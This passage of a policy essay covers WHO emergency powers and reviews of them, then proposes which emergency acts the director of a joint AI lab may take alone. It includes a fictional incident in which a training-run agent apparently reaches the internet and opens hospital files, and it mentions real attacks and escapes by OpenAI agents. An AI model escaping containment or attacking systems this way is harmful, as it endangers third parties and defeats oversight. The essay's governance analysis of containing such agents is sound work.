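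The fund also differed from his design. His committee wanted the money held outside the WHO and released only during a declared emergency, once the WHO had an approved spending plan. Under those rules, Tedros could not have released money for Ebola before he declared an emergency in May 2026. The delay therefore allowed governments to create a more useful fund, but it left the WHO without one in 2014.

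Governments moved more quickly on another of Fineberg's recommendations, and in 2011 they concluded an agreement on sharing flu viruses and vaccines. They were much slower to improve their ability to detect outbreaks. By November 2014, more than two years after the deadline in the Regulations, only 64 countries had told the WHO that they had the required capacities. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status. Stocking's panel said the world would have been "in a far better position" to face Ebola if governments had carried out the 2011 recommendations.

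Stocking's recommendations had mixed results. WHO (2015) welcomed the report and passed the idea of an intermediate alert level to another Review Committee, but governments rejected a similar proposal in the negotiations that ended in 2024. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that the WHO's formal response ignored her proposal for an independent board to oversee emergency work. The standing committee created in 2016 nevertheless does much of what she wanted.

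After COVID-19, governments amended the Regulations and negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, but they did not adopt the single seven-year term. In 2022 the body that had assessed the pandemic response complained that reform was too slow (Portfolio, *Ugyanannyira van felkészülve a világ egy új járványra, mint 2019-ben*, 2022). In 2026 the Independent Panel said that global health programmes had still not systematically absorbed the lessons (UA.News, *IPPPR warns of risk of a new global health crisis*, 2026). The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded in May 2026 that reforms "have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk" (The National, *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic*, 2026).

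Both bodies were partly assessing their own earlier advice, so they had some interest in finding that governments had done too little. But the record broadly supports them. The WHO could publish committee members' names on its own, and it now does. Recommendations that required governments to pay more or accept outside checks usually took years, and some were followed only after another disaster.

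### Whether inquiries hold a head to account

Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal argue that inquiries matter most when a head's acts are not binding and legal review is weakest. The WHO depends on its reputation because governments follow its advice only if they trust it. A critical report can damage that trust, discourage donors and hurt a Director-General's chances of re-election. A head who expects an inquiry therefore has a reason to act carefully.

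WHO elections offer little evidence that critical reviews hurt a Director-General's chances of reappointment. The Assembly reappointed Chan in 2012, a year after Fineberg's report, and Tedros in 2022, a year after the COVID-19 panel criticized the date of his declaration. Neither had an opponent. Stocking's report could not have lost Chan an election, because she was already in her second and last term. Tedros is now in his last term too, which ends in August 2027.

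The United States suspended its funding of the WHO in April 2020, before any panel had begun to examine the response to COVID-19. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal count the withdrawal of money as a form of accountability, but this suspension reflected one government's opinion rather than the findings of a review. They also warn that the WHO could become paralysed if every dissatisfied member opened its own inquiry.

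Criticism seems to affect a head's next decision, though not always for the better. Criticism over swine flu helped delay the 2014 Ebola declaration. Heads will tend to wait if critics punish false alarms more than delays. The finding that Tedros could have acted eight days earlier over COVID-19 may have encouraged him to declare the 2026 Ebola emergency without waiting for a committee, although he did not give that as a reason.

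Inquiries are the main form of accountability for non-binding acts, mostly because the alternatives are weaker. Inquiries have established facts that no court would have examined and have led to new rules and institutions, but no WHO Director-General has lost the post because of one.

### No known inquiry into the 2026 Ebola response

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an independent inquiry into the WHO's leadership of the Ebola response. An Africa CDC expert group completed a scientific review four months after the agency declared a continental emergency, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*. The group examined transmission, vaccines and contact tracing, and advised keeping the continental emergency in force, but it did not assess Tedros's decisions. The WHO's standing committee can assess them under its general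 mandate.

Tedros made the declaration within days of the first positive tests, so its speed would probably not be the hardest question for a review. On 20 May he said he expected the numbers to rise because of how long the virus had circulated before anyone detected it, according to Global News' *Ebola epidemic scale 'much larger' than known cases, WHO head says*. A review would have to explain that delay, and why the epidemic grew so large after such an early alarm. If it examined only the declaration, it could judge the WHO favorably even though the epidemic killed thousands.

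### What an independent review needs

The weaknesses of these reviews suggest several rules that governments could adopt before an emergency:

- **Appointment:** The political body chooses the chair, and the chair chooses the other members. Nobody who advised on the decisions may take part.
- **Trigger:** A review starts automatically after a serious emergency, including one in which the head did nothing. Otherwise the governments or officials most at fault can prevent it.
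- **Evidence:** Reviewers can read emails and drafts as well as final documents, and can interview staff in confidence.
- **Standard:** They judge decisions by what was known at the time and give the earliest date on which the head could reasonably have acted.
- **Responsibility:** They state which decisions the head made personally.
- **Publication:** They publish the report themselves and mark anything they had to remove.
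- **Follow-up:** The head and the member states reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, and someone else checks the results a year or two later.

Governments would still have to choose between speed and depth. METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents about six weeks after it happened, while the IAEA took more than four years to report on Fukushima. A short first report, followed by a fuller one, would let member states fix urgent problems without forcing reviewers to guess at causes. Stocking's panel did this in 2015, giving the Assembly preliminary findings in May and finishing in July.

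## Whether crises enlarge the authority of secretariats for good

Tedros could declare the Ebola emergency of May 2026 because governments had written that power into the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the WHO's secretariat had acted against SARS without it. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that one of the main ways international organizations gain lasting authority is by exceeding their normal limits in a crisis, after which they tend to keep the new powers.

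### Sudden jumps in authority

Scholars had mostly studied "mission creep", in which an organization's staff slowly take on tasks that governments do not notice or cannot agree to stop. Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist, describes a faster and more open expansion, which he calls an "authority leap". The organization takes on functions that its rules do not give it, intrudes on the rights of the states or people it governs, and says that the emergency makes this necessary.

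During SARS, the WHO's secretariat warned travellers away from parts of China and Canada, although the World Health Assembly had never given it that job. It also publicly rebuked China for withholding information, which China was legally entitled to do at the time.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council similarly went beyond its usual role of dealing with particular conflicts. Less than three weeks later, and without public debate, it ordered every state to criminalize support for terrorism and freeze suspects' assets. The order had no end date, and some of the duties it imposed came from a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had joined.

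International organizations can rarely force anyone to obey, so Kreuder-Sonnen thinks they need at least the tacit consent of their most powerful members to expand their authority in a crisis. The World Health Organization's SARS warnings offended China and Canada but did not harm other powerful states.

After the crisis, those who gained from the new powers try to keep them, and those who lost try to end or limit them. The result is called a ratchet if the powers become permanent and a rollback if opponents cut them back.

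He expects ratchets, in which emergency powers outlast the crisis, to be more common than reversals. The states that allowed an organization to take new powers are usually strong enough to protect them. Revoking those powers may require unanimity or a large majority, so a new power without an end date works much like a measure that continues until members vote to end it. International law also changes through practice, and an organization can cite an unpunished breach as a precedent.

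### Winning the argument afterwards

Some powers are nevertheless cut back. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, a book from the same year, Kreuder-Sonnen says the outcome depends on who wins a public argument over whether the measures were proportionate. Supporters say the measures were necessary and effective, while opponents say they were unnecessary, ineffective or too harmful to people's rights. An organization that loses this argument has to make concessions, because its authority depends on others accepting it.

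Explaining the outcome by which argument was more persuasive could easily become circular, since the winning argument will always look more persuasive. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a book summary, avoids this by tying persuasiveness to conditions outside the debate. Claims of necessity should convince more people if they see the crisis as severe and lasting. Claims of success need clear signs that the measures worked. Complaints about the harm done by the measures should be strongest when the measures interfere with widely recognized individual rights.

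### Six cases and how he codes them

Kreuder-Sonnen tests the theory on six cases, two from each of three organizations.

| Case | What the organization did | Outcome | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, from 2001 | Made general anti-terrorism rules for all states | Ratchet | Fear of terrorism lasted, and the rules limited states more than individuals |
| UN Security Council, from 2002 | Froze the assets of listed suspects, who had no legal remedy | Rollback | The lists denied people basic rights |
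| EU rescue loans, from 2010 | Lent to indebted governments on austerity terms | Ratchet | Lenders had better arguments and more institutional power |
| ECB, from 2010 | Supported indebted governments through bond programmes | Ratchet | The bank argued successfully that the programmes were necessary and worked |
| WHO, SARS, 2003 | Issued travel warnings and criticized governments | Ratchet | The response seemed to work |
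| WHO, swine flu, 2009 | Declared an emergency and a pandemic | Rollback | The disease was mild, so the response looked excessive |

He codes each outcome by what happened to the disputed power. A ratchet can be a change in the law, such as the 2005 Regulations, or a repeated practice. The Security Council made more general rules in 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and again in 2014 and 2017.

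A rollback can limit a power without removing it. The Council kept its sanctions lists but gave listed people better procedures for challenging them. An organization can therefore expand its authority in a crisis, undergo a rollback, and still have more authority than it had before the crisis, which a count of ratchets against rollbacks will not show.

The two Security Council cases are his best evidence against the view that powerful states simply get what they want. The United States and most other permanent members wanted the Council to keep both powers. In 2004 Brazil, India and Pakistan were among the states that objected to the Council's rule-making, but they won little outside support. Opposition to the sanctions lists began with a few campaign groups, which gained allies among governments, lawyers and parliamentarians.

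In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down EU measures that carried out the sanctions. Kreuder-Sonnen's summary treats the judgment as part of the public argument, but the court's rulings also threatened to stop EU governments from applying the lists at all, which the campaigners could not do. The court's jurisdiction may have mattered more in this case than better arguments.

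### What six cases can establish

Close study of a few cases can show how emergency powers become permanent and that this happens in very different organizations, but not how often it happens. The powers became permanent in four of Kreuder-Sonnen's six cases, but that does not mean two-thirds of emergency powers survive, because he chose crises in which an organization had already sharply expanded its authority. He accepts that this limits what he can infer about when such expansions happen.

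Vabulas (2020), reviewing Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), asks for a fuller set of cases that includes crises in which organizations could have used emergency powers but did not. The IAEA's caution over Fukushima in March 2011 would belong in that set.

The coding also depends on a disputed legal judgment. The permanent members of the Security Council always maintained that the 2001 rules were lawful, and the EU Court upheld the ECB's programme. A reader who agrees with them will not count those cases as leaps, because each body was using powers it already had.

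In Heupel and colleagues, Monika Heupel argues that organizations also make unusual powers look normal without winning any debate. The committee that oversees the Council's 2004 rules used reporting methods that governments already knew from human rights treaties, and the Council did not punish states that ignored the rules. Both choices gave opponents less to complain about. Heupel doubts that states have accepted a general Council power to legislate, since the Council has used it on only a few subjects.

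There is less evidence about secretariats than the table suggests. Governments made the decisions in both Security Council cases. In the rescue loans, the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund acted largely for the lending states. Central bankers ran the bond programmes. Only the WHO cases involve a head and staff acting more or less on their own.

### The WHO after SARS and after swine flu

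Those two cases were six years apart in the same organization, with nearly the same members, but ended differently. SARS killed 774 people, and person-to-person transmission stopped within months of the disease's discovery. The secretariat published accounts of its success while governments were negotiating the new Regulations. Some governments approved the new powers grudgingly, but all of them had seen similar action apparently work not long before.

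Critics had the better arguments after swine flu, because the disease was mild for most people and the WHO's pandemic alert had cost governments money. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that 22 European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts, and that the alert directly activated 11 of these contracts. The governments whose contracts were activated had to buy large amounts of vaccine that they never used.

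The swine flu case fits the theory well, but "rollback" overstates the result, because the Director-General of the World Health Organization kept the power to declare an emergency. The changes were mostly procedural, such as publishing the names of expert advisers and dealing better with their conflicts of interest. In 2024 governments authorized the Director-General to declare a higher level of alert, so the swine flu dispute did not lead to any lasting loss of legal power.

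The secretariat's legal powers also differed between the two crises. After SARS, governments could add to its authority simply by giving its warnings a legal basis, whereas in 2009 the Director-General was using a power that governments had already granted. It is also uncertain how much the secretariat did to stop SARS, which was not highly contagious. The theory requires only that governments believed the secretariat had succeeded, but if that success was largely luck, the power they granted because of it may disappoint them in the next crisis.

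### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe a further danger, the "emergency trap", in which each emergency makes the next one more likely. Once an organization can declare emergencies, its head faces fewer obstacles to treating the next problem as one. The head also has more reason to do so, because a declaration brings authority and others expect someone with the power to act to use it.

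Some scholars cite swine flu as a case of a secretariat eager to use a new emergency power. SARS had led governments to create the power, and the WHO used it at the first serious outbreak. In May 2009 the organization removed severity from its website's description of a pandemic, and in June it declared one. Fineberg's review committee, however, concluded that the WHO had delayed declaring the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with an eagerness to use the power.

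To prevent the trap, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that one body should decide whether an emergency exists and another how to respond. The WHO has not adopted this, and its Director-General still decides both. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen considered his duty to consult the affected states and the Emergency Committee "at best a very weak constraint". Tedros showed how weak it could be in 2026, when he declared the Ebola emergency two days before the committee met.

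The record since 2009 only partly supports the idea of a trap. Margaret Chan repeatedly convened a committee over MERS without declaring an emergency. She also held back at first over Ebola in 2014, as Tedros did in 2019. Tedros declared emergencies more readily over mpox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026. These swings look more like responses to the latest criticism than a steady growth in declarations.

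Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen say emergency powers also provoke resistance. Including resistance makes their theory more realistic but less useful for prediction, because either a rise or a fall in emergency declarations would be consistent with it.

### An objection to thinking in emergencies

The legal scholar Jasper Finke replied to the two researchers during the West African Ebola epidemic, in *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014). He agreed that emergency powers were essential but thought it misleading to describe a whole crisis in those terms. He compared emergency measures to painkillers, which relieve symptoms for a time but leave the cause untreated. He argued that a crisis is also a turning point that calls for long-term change, which emergency powers cannot provide and should not be used to pursue.

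He also pointed out that "emergency" can legally mean either freedom from the normal rules or a set of rules written in advance to limit discretion when events are confusing. He placed the WHO's Regulations closer to the second meaning, although their soft wording leaves the Director-General considerable freedom. A power to declare emergencies under such rules need not permanently enlarge a secretariat's authority.

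Astrid Séville, in Heupel and colleagues, prefers the word "crisis" to Carl Schmitt's "state of exception" because the latter would suspend all existing law, and nothing in recent Western experience has done that.

Finke's objection applies well to the Ebola epidemic of 2026, since a declaration could not pay health workers' wages or stop attacks on them. But he shares the two researchers' main worry, writing that emergency measures permanently change the legal order if they continue beyond a limited period.

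### Legal authority, money and influence

*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) compared how 75 organizations responded to the pandemic between March and June 2020. Those with greater bureaucratic capacity, meaning the staff and resources to act, were more likely to use the crisis to widen their activities. Debre and Dijkstra added on the LSE COVID-19 blog that formal authority had not mattered much.

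The study suggests that capacity can matter more than legal powers in the first weeks of a crisis. It does not refute Kreuder-Sonnen, because it covers four months and measures what organizations did, not which powers they kept. The WHO's recent history shows that an organization's capacity and legal powers can diverge widely.

| | After SARS, 2003–2005 | After swine flu, 2009–2011 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
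| Legal authority | Rose, with an express power to declare emergencies | Stayed the same, with more openness about advisers | Rose, with the new "pandemic emergency" |
| Money | The new power brought no funds of its own | Reviewers asked for a contingency fund, but governments did not create it until 2015 | Fell, with deep cuts to the main budget |
| Influence on states | Governments protested against travel warnings but worked to get them lifted | Many wealthy governments bought vaccine, then criticized the WHO | The United States and Canada restricted entry against its advice, while other donors sent aid |

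Whether crises have enlarged the WHO depends on the measure. Its legal authority grew through successive crises, but by 2026 its funding was shrinking, with the United States leaving.

A secretariat's influence does not simply follow from its legal powers. The WHO's travel advice arguably carried more weight in 2003, when it had no explicit legal basis, than in 2026, when it had one. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier advice was to avoid affected areas and the later advice was to keep borders open, which frightened travellers and governments are less willing to do.

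These differences also affect how governments can restrain the head of an organization. Members that dislike a power may find it easier to cut funding than to change a treaty. The United States, for example, suspended its WHO funding in 2020. A funding cut leaves the power in place for a successor, who may lack the staff to use it well.

### Rival explanations

If state interests decide whether emergency powers last, those powers should survive when the strongest members benefit from them and disappear when they do not. The Security Council's rule-making fits this prediction, since permanent members could veto any attempt to end it, but the sanctions lists fit it less well. Vabulas nevertheless asks whether emergency powers are just another way for powerful states to control organizations, and notes that such control at least reduces the risk of a runaway bureaucracy. The WHO's new alert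 level took effect for most members even though the United States rejected it, which suggests that one powerful state's opposition is not always enough to block a change.

If officials act out of bureaucratic self-interest, they will seek wider tasks in quiet times as well as in crises, and will describe problems in ways that call for more of their own work. *Global social policy ideas in the COVID-19 crisis*, a study of four organizations including the WHO and the World Bank, offers some evidence for the second prediction. It found that the organizations saw the pandemic as confirming what they already recommended. But self-interest alone cannot explain why Amano said so little about Fukushima, or why Chan waited in 2014.

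The third possibility is that governments let organizations keep new powers because the powers are needed. Vabulas observes that what Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet may be a reform, made because the old procedures could not handle an emergency. If so, powers should also grow after an organization has done too little. That happened at the IAEA, whose members asked it for forecasts after Fukushima although its head had not acted beyond his authority.

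The history of the WHO's Regulations supports both this view and Kreuder-Sonnen's. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that governments had discussed a wider emergency system since the mid-1990s, and that the secretariat had proposed one before SARS became an international crisis. Officials had therefore seen the need for years, but the talks made little progress until an outbreak gave them a successful example to cite.

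The next WHO Director-General, who takes over in August 2027, will provide another test of these explanations. Tedros declared an emergency before convening the committee, and this could become normal practice without any vote. If new powers survive because they are needed, his successor should do the same only when a disease is moving quickly and the evidence is strong. If they survive because of self-interest, the practice should spread to weaker cases. If state interests decide, it should depend on which countries a declaration names. Under Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, the practice should last if governments remember the 2026 declaration as necessary.

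## What the director of a joint AI lab should be able to do alone

By early December 2026 no group of states was running a frontier AI laboratory together, but some had begun to set up something close to one. On 2 December seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned non-profit research lab, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners promised €800 million over five years, and the countries planned to add 100 million hours a year on AI processors, which is about what 11,400 processors would supply running continuously.

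It is unclear whether EFAI will work at the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a lab for frontier models, while the press release stresses long-term research beyond large language models. The founders announced just over €1 billion, whereas *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European lab would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos complain that the Commission has used the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI schemes that fall far short of it.

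A consortium of states would own EFAI's lab, which would hire the researchers and choose the projects, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The founders had not yet set up the consortium or the lab, or chosen a director, and they planned to start work in the second quarter of 2027. They could therefore still agree on emergency rules before anyone needs them.

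### What the proposals say about a director

Most published plans for a joint lab describe its purpose and membership in detail but barely discuss its director. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted one secure facility to have a world monopoly on developing advanced AI. They called for ways to abort a training run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities, and said the consortium should stop building if it could not prove its models safe. They did not mention a director or a board, or say who would give either order. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same idea and lets new work begin once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe, but this rule does not establish who can stop a run urgently.

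Petropoulos and colleagues are the most explicit about the director's authority. Their Executive Director would have "overriding power" over four other directors and could appoint and dismiss them. A board of government representatives would appoint and replace the Executive Director and approve major decisions to scale up or distribute models, but would not control day-to-day operations. Those would presumably include pausing a training run, so the director could order a pause alone, but also the restart.

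The board would receive quarterly reports, so without a separate duty to give notice it might learn of an incident three months late. The blueprint proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, which would add checks when predefined triggers show that models have become more capable. Founders could make an emergency meeting one of those checks, although the blueprint's examples are closer supervision of large model releases and tighter internal security.

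Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) used a different precedent, Intelsat, the international organization that owned a global satellite network. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, would probably be used mainly for commerce, as satellites were. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turned the idea into a draft treaty with nine founding members, under which the United States would have 52% of the votes. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

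The draft treaty has no director and no emergency clause. The plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. It also splits the encrypted weights among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These safeguards are meant to stop one country, especially the United States, from seizing the project. They are less useful in an ordinary accident. Pausing and restarting are not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could decide either with its own votes. The note describes itself as work in progress and says many of its details are probably wrong.

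*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a body that would restrict AI development rather than carry it out. A Director-General would lead the body's technical staff. The staff could make decisions quickly, but any member of the Executive Council could veto them. The Council could also recall the Director-General. In a joint lab, the same veto would let one government cancel a pause that all the others supported.

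*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for an American project, offers the closest support for a limit based on reversibility. It suggests that the project's safety board could decide lower-risk, reversible matters by a simple majority and require a larger majority for decisions that might be irreversible. A joint lab could extend this principle by letting the director take the most urgent reversible decisions without a vote until members meet.

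### Protective and reversible acts

Under the rule proposed here, the director could take an action alone only if it is both protective and reversible. A protective action reduces exposure to a harm and gives no one a new capability. A reversible action is one whose effects members can undo with modest effort once they meet.

Each condition excludes actions that the other would allow. U Thant's withdrawal of UN troops from Sinai in 1967 protected the soldiers, but no vote could put them back. A director who offers a model to the public for a week can take it offline, but anyone could use it to write malicious software during that week.

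A treaty should state the test and also list the permitted acts, because a director under pressure can persuade herself that almost anything is protective. The UN's broad purposes did little to limit its spending in the 1962 case, but if a treaty's list omits releasing a model, there is little room to argue that the director may release one on her own.

| Act | Protective? | Reversible? | Director alone? |
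|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Yes | Yes, from saved weights, apart from the lost time | Yes, for a short period |
| Cut network access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend staff's use of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alert member states | Yes, if all get the same warning and it contains no method of attack | Mostly, since the lab can correct a false alarm | Yes, and the director must |
| Shut down a public service | Partly, because users may come to harm | Partly | Only if a substitute is running |
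| Restart a paused run | No | Only if nothing goes wrong | No |
| Delete the last copy of a model's weights | Yes | No | No |
| Deploy a new model | No | Partly | No |
| Release a model's weights | No | No | No |
| Hand a model to one state | No | No | No |

An alert can't be fully undone, because governments will remember what they read. A false alarm about an escaped agent could also embarrass a country or alarm its banks. But members can usually repair that damage with a correction, while a government that isn't warned cannot protect its own networks. The content of the warning matters more than the decision to send it. Twelve governments can better defend themselves if they know which traces to look for, but sending them the agent's working attack code would let each of them use it in attacks.

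The director might also want to hand a model to one state to protect it. During an attack, for example, the host country's cyber agency could take over the servers, since it may have better defenders than the lab. But the other members could not be sure that the agency would return the model, or that it would not keep a copy. The agency could instead send experts to work on the lab's machines under the lab's supervision, much as foreign teams work under the requesting state's direction after a nuclear accident.

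A director could use even a permitted power unfairly. She could suspend access only for researchers from one member state, or pause a project to help a company in her own country finish first. The rule should therefore require her to apply a measure wherever the same danger exists, and to give her reasons in the first notice.

### Three hard cases

The director should not be able to delete the last copy of a model's weights alone, even if thieves are copying the model. Deletion would prevent further copying, but it would do nothing about copies already stolen and would destroy evidence of how they got out. Disconnecting the storage and cancelling the access keys gives most of the same protection, and members can reverse both. Deleting a spare copy is harmless as long as a sealed one survives, so the ban need not cover spares.

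Deletion may still be the only response that would work in some emergencies, such as soldiers breaking into the building to seize the model. Founders who worry about this could authorize deletion in advance for that one event and require two people to agree to it. Another option is to split the weights, as Forethought proposes. If any six of the nine parts can rebuild the model, thieves who take the building get nothing usable, and four governments would have to destroy their parts before the model was lost.

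A pause is easy to reverse on its first day, but it does more harm each week as researchers leave, partners make other plans and rivals advance. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the lab has rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues assumed a worldwide ban on advanced AI development elsewhere. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, partly because being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable". EFAI would have no such protection from rivals.

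Competition can also weaken the safety argument for a long pause. If a less careful developer reaches the same capability first, the pause may have moved the danger elsewhere without reducing it. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause regardless of its rivals. The argument is easy to abuse, since a lab can nearly always name a competitor that takes more risks, and it is weak against a pause of a few days. It supports letting the director order only a short pause alone. Member governments, which can also negotiate with rivals, should then decide whether to extend it.

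The third case is a service that people depend on. Suppose hospitals use the lab's model to translate between doctors and patients, and the director learns that outsiders can make the model reveal private records. Leaving the model on exposes those records, while turning it off may leave a doctor unable to ask about an allergy. The director can often avoid this choice by switching to an older model, blocking new users or disabling the feature that leaks. Switching works only if the lab has kept the older model ready, which should be a condition for launching the service.

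If a service has no substitute, the director should have to give users a few hours' notice and get the council chair's agreement before shutting it down, unless the service is already hurting people faster than its loss would. This exception leaves some room for judgment, but without it the director would have to keep a harmful system running while waiting for the chair's agreement.

### An illustrative threshold for acting alone

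A simple calculation can show how sure a director should be before she acts. The model is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *h* is the harm that the act averts each day if the danger is real.
- *c* is what the act costs each day if the alarm is false.
- *K* is a one-off, irreversible cost of the act, also counted only if the alarm is false.
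- *T* is the number of days until members can meet.

If the director acts at once, she averts an expected harm of p × h × T before members meet. The expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × (c × T + K). She should act alone if the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by (1 − p) × h × T gives the condition:

p/(1 − p) > (c + K/T)/h

The left side is the odds that the danger is real. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives odds of 0.25.

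If h = 100, c = 5 and T = 3, in any unit of harm, the right side for a pause is 5/100, or 0.05, because a pause has no irreversible cost and K is 0. The director should pause if she thinks the probability of real danger is above about 5%. For deleting a model that would be worth 400 if the alarm proved false, the right side is (5 + 133)/100, or 1.38, so she should delete it only if she thinks the probability is above 58%.

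| Days until members meet | Threshold for a pause (K = 0) | Threshold for deletion (K = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 89% |
| 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 10 | 5% | 31% |
| 30 | 5% | 15% |

With these figures, a director would be right to pause whenever the probability reached 5%, even though 19 out of 20 such alarms would be false. Members who want early pauses must therefore expect many needless ones, and should not treat each as a blunder.

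The time until members can meet does not affect the threshold for a pause, because the benefits and drawbacks of pausing both build up day by day. The threshold for deletion, however, depends heavily on it. If members can meet in half a day, a director who acts alone prevents only half a day of harm, but the model is still lost permanently. A lab that can assemble its council quickly therefore has less reason to give its director drastic powers, and a reliable video link may be more useful than a longer list of emergency powers.

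The last row compares deletion with doing nothing, which makes deletion seem the better choice if members cannot meet for a month, but the director could pause instead. Suppose a pause averts 95 of the 100 units of daily harm, and deletion would avert the other 5 at no extra daily cost. The threshold for deleting the model rather than just pausing is then about 96% with a three-day wait, and still 73% with a 30-day wait.

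The model also assumes that each day of a pause causes the same loss. If the loss were 5 on the first day and rose by 5 each day as rivals pulled ahead, it would total 30 over three days and 2,325 over 30 days. The threshold for justifying a pause would then rise from about 9% for three days to 44% for 30 days, so a suspicion that easily justifies the shorter pause may be far too weak to justify the longer one.

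Counting the irreversible loss only when the alarm is false favors deletion. It assumes that a truly dangerous model is worth nothing, although investigators might need it to find out what went wrong. If the lab loses 400 whether or not the alarm is false, no probability of danger would justify deletion in the three-day example, because deletion could avert at most 300.

The biggest weakness of the calculation is that *p*, the chance of danger, is hard to estimate. In an emergency, the director does not know whether it is 4% or 40%, and she may prefer the estimate that justifies what she already wants to do. Harm also does not always build up day by day. Thieves can copy a model in an hour, and stopping them after that achieves nothing. The calculation is more useful for drafting rules in advance than for deciding a case during an emergency. It supports setting a low bar for pauses and leaving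 deletion to the members.

### A fictional incident, hour by hour

The lab, incident and votes in this example are fictional. Twelve states own the lab and have one vote each, and its council needs seven votes to pass any motion. The lab's treaty contains the list of permitted acts above. The director must notify all members within two hours of acting, and the council must meet within 48 hours.

| Time since the alarm | What happens |
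|---|---|
| 0:00 | At 02:00 on a Tuesday, monitoring software reports that an agent in a training run may have reached the internet. The duty engineer has 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, a limit borrowed from OpenAI. |
| 0:30 | She cannot. She pauses the run, cuts its network link and wakes the director. |
| 0:45 | The system copies the logs, the current weights and a record of all staff commands to a store in another member state. Nobody at the lab can alter that copy. |
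| 1:00 | The director finds that two other runs use the same network settings. She pauses both and suspends staff's use of the model. |
| 2:00 | She sends all twelve governments the same notice, which lists what she has stopped and what she does not yet know. The logs show that the agent opened files at a hospital, so she also warns the hospital and the authorities in its country. |
| 3:00 | A public translation service uses the same model. She switches it to the previous version. |
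| 12:00 | One member asks for the agent's attack code. She refuses and sends every member the traces that would reveal an intrusion. |
| 30:00 | The council meets by video. The director reports, and the chair of an independent expert board gives a separate account. |
| 33:00 | A motion to restart the first run fails by six votes to six, so the pause continues. The council votes seven to five to restart the other two with new network settings. |
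| Day 9 | Engineers have found the fault, and outside testers have failed to repeat the escape. The council votes nine to three to restart the first run from weights saved before the incident. |
| Day 30 | Independent reviewers, whom the council's chair selected, publish a short first report. A fuller one follows within six months. |

At 0:30 the engineer might put the chance of a real escape at 20%. That is well above the 5% threshold for a pause in the earlier example, but far below the probability of about 76% that deletion would require with members 30 hours away.

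The lab copies its records before anyone starts repairs, because an engineer who changes the network settings to close the security hole may also erase evidence of how the agent got through. The copy needs to include staff commands as well as the agent's actions, because without them reviewers could not tell whether the agent escaped on its own or someone let it out.

The director took only actions on her list, so the council's votes decide what happens next and do not ratify what she did. If she had also deleted the weights, the council could have condemned or forgiven her, but it could not have restarted the run.

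Parts of the story are optimistic. The software detected the escape as it began, whereas OpenAI discovered many of its 2026 incidents only when it reviewed old activity. If the lab had learned of the hospital break-in two months later, there might have been nothing left to pause, and the useful duties would have been to give notice and preserve records. Twelve governments might also struggle to send someone with authority to a meeting at 30 hours' notice. The IEA's members met about as quickly in March 2026, but the IAEA's board took ten days to meet after Fukushima.

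### Whether a pause should last until members lift it

The tied vote at hour 33 kept the first run paused because the fictional treaty continues a pause until the council votes to lift it. Under a lapse rule, the same tie would have restarted the run with the fault unrepaired. The lab can resume a run a week late with some loss, but it may be unable to recover an agent that escapes again and copies itself to other people's computers.

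A continuation rule would also give the director a reason to call the council. The director of an AI lab will usually want to restart work, because governments pay her to produce research, unlike a head who wants an emergency measure to continue. If only the council can lift a pause, she has to convene it and show its members what she has repaired.

Opponents of such a rule can point out that a government with a successful AI company at home might be content to see the joint lab idle. If a restart needed two-thirds of the votes, five of twelve members could keep the lab closed. A director would also hesitate to order a pause if she feared it would last several months. Under a lapse rule, she could order one on a weak suspicion, knowing it would end on its own.

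That second objection is the stronger one, because the threshold model recommends pausing early on weak evidence. But a lapse rule answers it by letting the run restart after a deadline, whether or not it is safe. A government that wanted the AI model quickly could bring about a restart that no majority had approved by staying away from the meeting, talking until the deadline passed or asking for more data.

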